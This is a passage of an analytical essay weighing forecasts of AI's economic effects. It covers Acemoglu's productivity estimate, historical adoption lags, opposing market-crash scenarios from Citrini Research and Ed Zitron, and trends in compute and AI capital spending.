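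Because the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the answer. The table also tries some inputs that seem more reasonable in 2026.

| Inputs | Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Ten-year TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Exposure doubled | 39.8% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Share worth automating doubled | 19.9% | 46% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Cost saving doubled | 19.9% | 23% | 28.8% | 1.3% |
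| All three doubled | 39.8% | 46% | 28.8% | 5.3% |
| Wider exposure | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| Wider exposure, half worth automating | 50% | 50% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with cost saving doubled | 50% | 50% | 28.8% | 7.2% |

The 50% for exposure has some support from Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated that software built on language models would raise the share of exposed tasks to between 47% and 56%. Today's agents are software of that kind, but the substitution is rough because the estimate doesn't weight tasks by pay. The 23% is the input that most needs replacing, because a firm in 2024 often had to build a computer vision system for each task, while one language model handles thousands. Nobody has measured the new figure across the economy, so the 50% that replaces it in the table is a guess. The cost saving is just as uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)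 found measurable productivity gains within narrow tasks and only early, mixed evidence for whole economies.

Survey data also suggest that Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of 4.6% of tasks may be too low. Narayanan's slides cite a survey from August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, when 40% of US adults had taken up generative AI. It found that people used the technology for 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Hours worked with help from AI are not the same as automated tasks, but the top of that range is already three-quarters of Acemoglu's estimate.

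Even so, the last row of the table adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That would be a major economic event, but far smaller than what AI 2027 forecasts. Getting explosive growth requires changing the formula as well as the inputs, because Hulten's theorem works for small changes and the 0.66% covers only two channels: AI taking over tasks, and AI making people better at the tasks they keep. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, goes through the paper channel by channel. Acemoglu also lists improvements to tasks that machines already do and the creation of new tasks, but neither adds to the headline number. Faster scientific research, on which the rapid forecasts depend, doesn't add to it either.

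Acemoglu responds in the MIT article that nobody yet knows where new tasks will come from. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a calculation, but a weaker reason to treat their value as zero in a forecast. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes low growth estimates in general for covering only models of roughly GPT-4's generation. The 0.66% is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would do once firms had adopted it.

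### How long earlier technologies took

According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised productivity later and less than people had believed. The gains came only after 1830, although James Watt's engine had been on sale since the 1770s. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to have much effect on overall productivity.

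Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example more than any other technology. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920, and productivity surged in the 1920s. Early adopters had gained little because they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor in the same place, according to an article from the publisher O'Reilly. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

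Computers took less time, but offices still needed a couple of decades to pass 50% adoption of personal computers, according to *Machine dreams*, an article on how technologies spread. EY's *Tech disruptions can inform the economic impact of AI* dates the start to the 1970s. US labour productivity was growing by about 0.5% a year in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth exceeded 2% a year only from 1998 to 2005.

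| Technology | First commercial use | Half of potential users | Clear productivity gains | Years from first use to gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine (Britain) | 1770s | – | After 1830 | More than 50 |
| Electric motors (US factories) | 1880s | About 1920 | 1920s | About 40 |
| Personal computers (US) | 1970s | 1990s | 1998–2005 | 20–25 |
| Internet (US) | Early 1990s | About 2000 | 1998–2005, together with computers | 5–10 |

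The internet row is the least certain because its gains can't be separated from those of computers and its start date is debatable. Counting from the research networks of the 1970s would make the lag over 20 years. AI's start date is debatable too. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, a lag as long as electricity's would put large gains in the early 2060s, one as long as computers' in the mid-2040s, and one as long as the internet's in about 2027–2032. Counting from 2012, when deep learning took off, would make each date ten years earlier. Four cases are too few to show which date is right, but they make large economy-wide gains before 2027 look unlikely.

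The lags in the table also get shorter over time, which is a reason for caution about relying on the electricity figure. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, finds the same trend in a much larger set of technologies. The average time from invention to first use in a country was almost 50 years for the telegraph, about 36 for the car, and less than 20 for the mobile phone. These lags only measure how long a technology took to arrive, but WIPO also describes a study of how quickly use spread. For 31 household appliances in the United States, the time from limited use to near saturation roughly halved between the middle of the twentieth century and the 1980s.

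Most successful technologies follow an S-curve, with slow adoption at first, then rapid growth, then a plateau. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found adoption among US firms slow, steady and still confined to a small minority, as one would expect early on the curve. Slow early adoption is weak evidence of how fast adoption will be in the middle of the curve, because on a standard (logistic) S-curve, going from 1% to 10% of firms takes slightly longer than going from 10% to 50%. WIPO warns that economists fit these curves after the event, and that the curves don't explain what sets the pace.

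### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics can also mislead while firms are reorganising. Measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The company takes five of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI. Statisticians still count 100 workers but only 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The company has gained a better way of working, but the statistics don't count that as output. The next year all 100 workers are back and make 110 units. Measured productivity is now 10% above where it started and almost 16% above the low point. The rise from the low point overstates the improvement because part of it comes from five people returning to production.

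The J-curve explains how firms could be investing heavily in AI before any gains appear in the national figures. But the figures would look just as flat if AI had little effect, so the J-curve can also be used to excuse a lack of results. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the firms that reorganised earliest outperform similar firms that didn't. People who expect rapid change can also appeal to the J-curve, because it doesn't specify how soon the upswing comes. The economist Michael Spence argued on interest.co.nz that if large employers such as health care and construction keep lagging behind technology and finance, the J-curve will be flatter and the gains will come later.

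### Reasons AI might spread faster

AI has attracted users faster than any technology in the table, and now has more than a billion. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of US employees say they use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption AI reached in two. Anthropic sells AI, but the comparison is with published data, and other sources also find that AI spread faster.

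Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". By deployment they mean only that a product has been released, and they care about how long people use it and what for. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. They add that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in its first two months, but that growth then slowed sharply, to about 200 million users a year later. WIPO, however, gives roughly 500 million unique users a month by mid-2023. The two sources probably count different things, perhaps regular users in one case and visitors in the other.

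The point about intensity is good, but the thinking models are an awkward example. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that their use jumped when OpenAI made GPT-5 choose the model automatically. Hundreds of millions of people did not have to learn anything new. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation may be a design problem that a supplier can fix quickly.

AI also needs little new equipment, since people can use a chatbot on a phone or computer they already have. WIPO gives this as a main reason generative AI has spread quickly, and contrasts it with electric cars, which have spread slowly because they need charging networks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access probably made adoption "slightly faster", but think it mostly makes adoption feel faster, because people now have to decide about each new tool as soon as they hear of it. The history of electricity,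 at least, supports them, since factories that already had motors still waited years for the gains.

The remaining delay depends on the industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years for approval, training and integration into clinics. These delays are long enough to make a forecast for 2027 wrong, but much shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

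The arrival of capable agents is a stronger objection to Acemoglu's argument than to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Of Acemoglu's three inputs, only the cost saving came from experiments with AI assistants, but all three predate capable agents, and an agent that finishes a whole job could change each of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't rely on the limits of current models. They point to radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The profession is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists outperform AI at any particular skill.

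A critic could answer that radiology software only read images, while an agent might also do the paperwork and scheduling around them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to using past technologies as the reference class. It argues that AI's impact may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. The disagreement about jobs over the next decade is smaller than the title suggests. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

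## Two opposite cases for a market crash

Most of the forecasts so far concern work and output. Investors also worry about a crash in share prices, and two well-known forecasts of one start from opposite premises. In the first, AI works so well that it destroys the incomes people need to buy things. In the second, AI earns too little to repay what companies have spent on it. Evidence for one is often evidence against the other, so anyone who fears a crash needs to be clear about which they mean.

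### A crash because AI works too well

The first case comes from Citrini Research, an investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023. On 22 February 2026, the firm and co-author Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. The preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". By the memo's date, US unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 high of about 8,000, which would put it at about 5,000.

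Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, and the economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, describe how the economy gets there:

1. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Employers lay these people off, and profits rise.
2. Employers spend the savings on more AI, which allows more layoffs. The scenario has no natural brake on this loop.
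3. Agents also undercut middlemen. Dozens of new delivery apps, built cheaply with coding agents, pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to drivers, and DoorDash's margins almost vanish.
4. People who have lost well-paid jobs spend less. Output still grows in the statistics, but the income goes to the owners of computing power. Citrini calls this "Ghost GDP".
5. Companies write their own software instead of paying subscriptions. Software firms such as Zendesk, which private equity owners bought with borrowed money, default on their loans from private credit funds.
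6. Former high earners with good credit records stop paying their mortgages, in a market worth $13 trillion.

If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, there would be a 26% chance of all six happening. Some steps are easier to accept than others. Krugman, for example, grants that technology can wipe out an industry quickly, as streaming did to video rental shops after 2005. The fourth step, the claim that higher output can leave the economy short of buyers, sets this scenario apart.

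### The sell-off

On Monday 23 February, the day after the essay came out, the Dow Jones fell about 800 points. IBM lost about 13%, according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026). Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, shared the essay with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

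Krugman thought the essay may have played a role, but investors had other reasons to be nervous that week. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, Trump had responded with new ones, and people feared an attack on Iran. The essay also contained no new facts about the economy, so any effect it had on prices is evidence of how anxious investors were and hardly any evidence that its scenario is likely.

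### What the critics got right

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, wrote the most detailed reply, which Lichtenberg summarises. Flight noted that job adverts for software engineers were up 11% on the year before and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable at the time. He then objected that even if AI improves itself in a loop, its adoption by firms might not speed up in the same way, since adoption usually follows an S-curve. He also suggested that the price of compute could limit the second step. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more compute than the world now uses, which would push up its price, and employers would stop replacing people once the compute cost more than the person. This would slow the process more than stop it, because better chips keep lowering the cost of compute.

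Flight's main objection is to the fourth step. Suppose a worker earns $100,000 and spends $90,000. If the employer replaces the worker with AI and the money goes to shareholders who spend only $40,000 of it, consumer spending falls by $50,000. But total spending falls only if the remaining money sits idle. Flight points out that firms reinvest profits, pay them out or pay tax on them. In Citrini's own second step, employers spend their savings on AI, and that spending is income for the people who build chips and data centres. Competition also lowers prices, which leaves customers with more to spend.

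Krugman makes the same argument about demand and says he can't think of a case in which technological disruption of this kind caused a general crisis. The technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. He allows an exception if the people and firms who lose from AI have a lot of debt, because they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of that in February.

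The last two steps of the scenario are meant to supply this debt, and they deserve a closer look than the replies gave them. The mortgage step looks weak. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reported that household debt was low by past standards relative to GDP and that most homeowners had substantial equity, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary in Chinese. Homeowners with equity who lose their jobs can sell their houses instead of defaulting. Private credit looks shakier, because shares in business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller firms, had fallen and funds were limiting withdrawals. That is compatible with Citrini's fifth step, though investors may have had many other reasons to leave such funds.

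The best answer to the critics comes from economic history. Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades around 1800 when British output per head rose while wages stagnated. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute had noticed a similar pattern in the United States, where recent productivity gains were going to profits and workers' share of income was falling. Flight may therefore be right about total income but wrong about most people's pay for longer than the length of a career.

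This also counts against an optimistic reply in the same format. Bloch (2026), in *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, imagines equally capable machines and an unemployment rate of 3.1% in June 2028, and argues that the pessimists' assumptions have failed every test for two centuries. But the Engels' pause was happening roughly two centuries ago. The pause doesn't support Citrini's crash either. It is a precedent for an unequal boom, because British workers went decades without much of a raise while the economy kept growing on the profits that factory owners invested.

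### What has happened to the 2026 part of the scenario

In the scenario, a first wave of layoffs "due to human obsolescence" begins early in 2026. Profit margins widen, earnings beat expectations, and by October the S&P 500 is near 8,000 and the Nasdaq is above 30,000.

The scenario was right about market optimism. The Federal Reserve's November report described rising expected earnings and high share valuations, which it attributed partly to enthusiasm for AI. The scenario's predictions about jobs have been less accurate. Job adverts for software engineers were rising when the essay appeared, and in July Anthropic's head of economics found no material rise in US unemployment because of AI. Individual firms may well have cut jobs because of AI, but the scenario requires enough job cuts to affect national spending.

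The half of Citrini's story that has come true is weak evidence for it, because AI 2027 also had share prices rising strongly in 2026, and any story in which AI goes well could include the same rise. A large loss of office jobs while profits are rising distinguishes Citrini's story, but that has not happened yet. Unemployment would have to start climbing very soon to reach 10.2% by June 2028.

### A crash because AI earns too little

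Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, is the best-known advocate of the opposite case. He says that "all of this ends when the money runs out". He writes in *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026) that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make "single-digit billions of dollars maybe, some day". Zitron also has an incentive, because he sells subscriptions to readers who expect a crash, but most of his figures come from company filings and the financial press.

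Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, bases his argument on a chain of payments. AI companies such as OpenAI rent computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, which borrow or use their profits to build data centres and buy chips. He cites an estimate that Microsoft had about $34 billion of AI revenue in its last financial year, $24.1 billion of it from OpenAI. Microsoft's capital spending that year was about $115 billion. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would lose about 70% of its AI revenue and still have to pay for the data centres.

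OpenAI depends on investors for much of that money. In autumn 2026 it tried to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion. Zitron, in *Running Dry* (2026), took this as a sign that the money was running out, but his own figures suggest that OpenAI could cover operating losses at the present rate for close to three years. It had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and Amazon and SoftBank have since put in another $65 billion. The money would run out sooner if losses grew, and OpenAI's contracts for computing power will push costs up.

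Two weeks after Zitron's article, Anthropic went public at $83 a share, a price above the range it had set, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), so buyers paid about $93.5 billion. The valuation was below the $2 trillion that had been talked about a month or so before, but a sale of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors are running out of money for AI.

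### Circular financing and debt

Some of the money in the chain returns to the company that spent it. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip company's chips. The chip company reports $10 billion in sales, and its share price may rise, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon has a roughly similar arrangement with OpenAI. It invested $35 billion in OpenAI in July 2026 and also sells it computing power. In Zitron's satire *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive boasts about chips that his customers can't afford because they lose so much money.

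Circular deals are not fraudulent in themselves. A supplier that lends to a growing customer does well if the customer later earns enough to repay the loan. But these deals can expose the supplier to several losses at once. According to the Federal Reserve's report, chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers use as security for loans. If demand for AI fell, a chip maker would lose sales, its stake in the customer would lose value, and it would have to pay out on the guarantees as second-hand chip prices dropped.

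Borrowing has also grown quickly. The same report counts more than $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt now makes up about 31% of bonds issued by financially strong companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6%. Large US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the technology firms, developers and funds involved, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

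Much of what the companies owe doesn't count as debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that leases, contracts and guarantees at seven companies have grown faster than the companies' debt. About $1 trillion of these commitments is for leases that have not started. The other $2 trillion or so is for guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a company pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that such commitments could magnify losses if investments fall in value, and that complex financing makes it harder to see who would bear those losses.

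Zitron adds up Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to get $4.6 trillion, but that total overstates the possible losses. The same dollar can appear twice, first as money OpenAI owes Microsoft for computing power and then as money Microsoft owes the owner of a data centre. The payments are also spread over many years, and a company that no longer needs a building may find another tenant.

Lenders are only slightly worried so far. Zitron, in *Credit Crunch* (2026), notes that $18 billion of debt for Oracle's data centres was trading at 84 cents on the dollar in October, but part of that discount comes from higher interest rates, which lower the price of any older bond. The Federal Reserve found that the extra interest companies pay compared with the government was still below its long-run median. People in the financial sector expressed more concern in the Federal Reserve's autumn survey, where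 87% of respondents named AI as an important risk to financial stability, up from 50% in May (赵, *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*, 2026). Some of them meant cyberattacks, though, and not only financing.

### How much AI has to earn

A simple calculation makes the bubble argument easier to test. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on equipment and want a 10% yearly return on it. The equipment has to bring in the same amount each year as the repayments on a loan:

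yearly payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where P is the amount spent, r is the return and n is the number of years the equipment earns money. Over five years this gives $264 billion a year, and over three years $402 billion. Both figures are before running costs. If electricity, repairs and staff took 30% of revenue, the five-year figure would rise to $377 billion.

The answer depends heavily on how long chips stay worth using. In 2025, large cloud companies mostly assumed five or six years in their accounts. A chip can run that long and still lose most of its value, because customers pay for computing and newer chips do more of it for the same cost. If rents fell in line with the 1.35-fold yearly improvement that Dean assumed for AI 2027, a five-year-old chip would earn less than a quarter of what it earned when new. The equipment would then have to bring in about $417 billion in its first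 year to earn 10% over five years, because it would earn so little in later years.

Rents are under no such pressure at the moment. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to buy extra computing power at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this power "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. This suggests a shortage, though shortages during a building boom often end when the new buildings open.

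The two largest independent AI companies had the following results:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports OpenAI's revenue, and Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports its loss. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not quite comparable. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay when they buy its models through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Quarterly revenue is still safer to use than the annualised rates that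 companies announce. In October OpenAI gave a rate of about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

Together the two companies took in $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion a year at that pace.

| Years the equipment earns money | Needed each year per $1 trillion | Multiple of $108 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $402 billion | 3.7 |
| 5 | $264 billion | 2.4 |
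| 10 | $163 billion | 1.5 |

The comparison leaves out other AI revenue, such as Google's and Meta's. It is also generous, because AI companies must also pay their staff from this revenue. Adding all of Microsoft's AI revenue would be a mistake, since most of it is money that OpenAI has already counted or raised. In the third quarter, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion, as much as its entire revenue.

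So AI revenue isn't yet enough to repay $1 trillion of equipment on these terms. But Zitron's "single-digit billions" is far too low if he means revenue, and the gap could close quickly. Combined revenue grew about fivefold in a year, and it would reach the five-year figure if it grew 2.4-fold in the next. If the stock of equipment doubled in the meantime, revenue would have to grow 4.9-fold. The bubble argument therefore depends on whether revenue or spending grows faster, which one year's shortfall can't show.

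Even Anthropic shows signs of strain. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, mostly on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) mentions another $150–175 billion in estimated payments outside that total. Contracts like these make sense only for a company that expects to become several times larger. But the third-quarter loss included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit.

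### What happened in earlier investment booms

The usual precedents are the railway and telecoms booms.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Investment at the peak | About 7% of GDP | About 1% of GDP |
| What investors lost | Railway shares fell by about two-thirds from 1845 to 1850 | WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and the Nasdaq 100 fell 77% |
| What stayed useful | About 6,000 miles of track by 1850, the core of the national network | Fibre-optic cable that later carried cheap broadband |

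The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, did not regain its 2000 peak until 2015. The Federal Reserve thinks the pace of AI investment may soon exceed that of the telecom boom. It adds that large cloud companies' strong profits reduced their need for debt, at least until this year. Many telecom firms had little except debt to fund their investment, which is one reason to expect fewer bankruptcies this time.

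These cases are a poor guide to how likely a crash is. After two crashes in two booms, Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance of a crash in the next one, but people remember these booms because they ended badly. A fair count would cover every large wave of investment, including those that paid off and now get little attention. The two cases are more useful for judging how bad a crash can be and what is left afterwards.

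AI compares badly on that second point. Track and fibre last for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply and wait for customers, but chips lose most of their value within a few years. After an AI crash the buildings, power connections and trained models would remain, but much of the money would have gone into equipment that was by then out of date.

### How to tell the two cases apart

Share prices fall in both cases, so a crash alone would not show which forecaster was right. The events before it would differ.

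| What to watch | AI destroys incomes | AI earns too little |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Grows fast until the crash | Stalls or falls behind the payments due |
| Rents for older chips | Stay high | Drop as chips stand idle |
| Profit margins of ordinary firms | Rise as payrolls shrink | Change little |
| Office jobs | Disappear before shares fall | Disappear afterwards, as in other recessions |
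| First large defaults | Software companies, then mortgages | Data-centre developers and AI companies |

The spread of losses across companies would be another clue. Zitron calculates that nine companies tied to AI make up 28.9% of the S&P 500. If they alone fell by 77%, as the Nasdaq 100 did, the index would lose about 22%. Citrini's 38% fall would require the other companies to fall by about 22% as well, which is more likely if customers have lost their incomes. Losses from a bursting bubble could still spread that far if it caused a banking crisis.

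In late 2026, fast-growing revenue and expensive computing power fit the first case, while OpenAI's losses and difficulty raising money fit the second. But evidence is missing for the most important part of the first case, a large loss of office jobs.

Weak revenue could also be misleading, because AI might work very well and still earn little. If competing companies keep cutting prices, most of the benefit goes to customers, much as railway passengers gained from lines that ruined their shareholders. Comparing revenue with use can distinguish this case from a lack of demand. If use keeps rising while revenue stalls, customers want the product, but investors can still lose their money.

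## Can computing power and spending keep growing this fast?

The forecasts of rapid change assume that AI developers will keep adding compute at roughly the recent pace. Forecasts often mix up several quantities called "compute" that grow at very different rates, so whether developers can keep up that pace depends partly on which quantity is meant.

### What is growing, and how fast

Most of the best figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. The table combines figures from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, with other recent estimates.

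| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the largest model | About 5-fold | Forecast for 2026–2028 |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Cost of those training runs | 3.5-fold | Recent trend |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Total compute installed | 2.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Year to mid-2026 |
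| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold | 2025 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 |

Parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, are the easiest of these to misread. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) uses the memory of planned chips to forecast that the largest models will grow from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028, a 24-fold rise. But a modern model uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), and Nesov expects that share to fall. The parameters used per token would rise only sixfold, and training compute 15-fold. Leading companies rarely publish any of these numbers, so even the starting figures are informed guesses.

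The 2.5-fold figure, a doubling about every nine months, is for new chips. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, sales of computing power grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and the data end before Nvidia had recorded any sales of its next generation of chips.

Capacity to run agents has grown faster than total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, largely because of newer chips. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory. Agents work with long documents and histories, so memory speed often limits them more than arithmetic speed does, and memory speed has been improving faster.

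A single company's computing power can also grow faster than the world's total. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold over those two years. It rose more than electricity use because newer chips do more computation per watt.

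### Have training runs outgrown those of early 2025?

The largest training runs seem to have stopped growing for about a year. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5.

One reason is that developers had found a way to improve their models with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that they were rapidly adding compute to the later stage of training, in which models practise reasoning. That pace couldn't last much more than a year, because once the later stage made up most of the training compute, tripling it would nearly triple the total. The article therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5, and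 probably more than GPT-4.5.

Companies were also using their chips for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers testing many training recipes on a small scale before paying for a very large run. They had some reason for caution, since xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not clearly better than smaller rivals.

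The prediction about GPT-6 came true. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far. That run was therefore larger than the one for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's model from early 2025. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 chips online next.

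It is less clear how much larger the newest training runs are than earlier ones. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If OpenAI ran them at 40% of that rate for three months, the run used about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run whose size is known, used about 5 × 10²⁶, and Nesov puts the largest runs of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷. If runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one 14 months after Grok 4's release in July 2025 would have used about 3.3 × 10²⁷. So the largest runs are growing again but are probably behind the trend.

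Models improved quickly during the pause, so it matters less than it may seem. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had gained about 6 points a year. A forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs in early 2025 would have underestimated this progress.

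### Extending the trend for four years

If the computing power of chips sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, in four years it will be about 39 times as high:

2.5⁴ ≈ 39

Part of this growth costs nothing extra, because each dollar buys a better chip. After inflation, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 leaves 1.68, so spending has to grow by about 68% a year. Over four years:

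39 ≈ 7.9 (more dollars) × 4.9 (more compute per dollar)

The split agrees well with companies' actual spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had been rising by about 70% a year and that their guidance for 2026 implied similar growth. Google and Amazon each planned to spend about $200 billion that year. Worldwide, AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. According to the article, rapid growth might not continue after 2026.

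If annual AI investment started at $1 trillion and grew 68% a year, it would reach almost $8 trillion after four years. If the world economy grew 3% a year over the same period, that would be nearly 7% of world output. Railway investment briefly reached about the same share of British output at its peak in the 1840s, but that was in only one country. As a share of US GDP, AI investment would rise from 3% to over 20%.

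These shares are sensitive to the price of chips. The same article used an older estimate that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, spending would have to grow by 92% a year and would reach about 12% of world output. The calculation also assumes that buildings and power equipment become cheaper per unit of compute as fast as chips do. If they don't, spending would have to be even higher.

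A full 39-fold rise by 2030 therefore looks unlikely unless AI first makes the economy grow much faster. Some people who expect rapid change think it will, but the extra growth would have to come early enough to pay for the chips.

The total amount of installed computing power would keep growing even if spending on it stopped rising. Suppose sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year and companies then hold their spending flat. The same money would buy more computing power each year as chips improved, and the installed total would grow by about 90% in the first year and 70% in the second if no old chips were retired.

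### What could slow growth, and when

Chip manufacturing already limits growth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. For requests of medium length, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 6 billion tokens a second, compared with demand of 200 million to 4 billion. If both trends continued, demand would overtake supply between spring 2026 and early 2029. The early end looks more likely, since the price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Supply is also increasing, though, and the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of the year.

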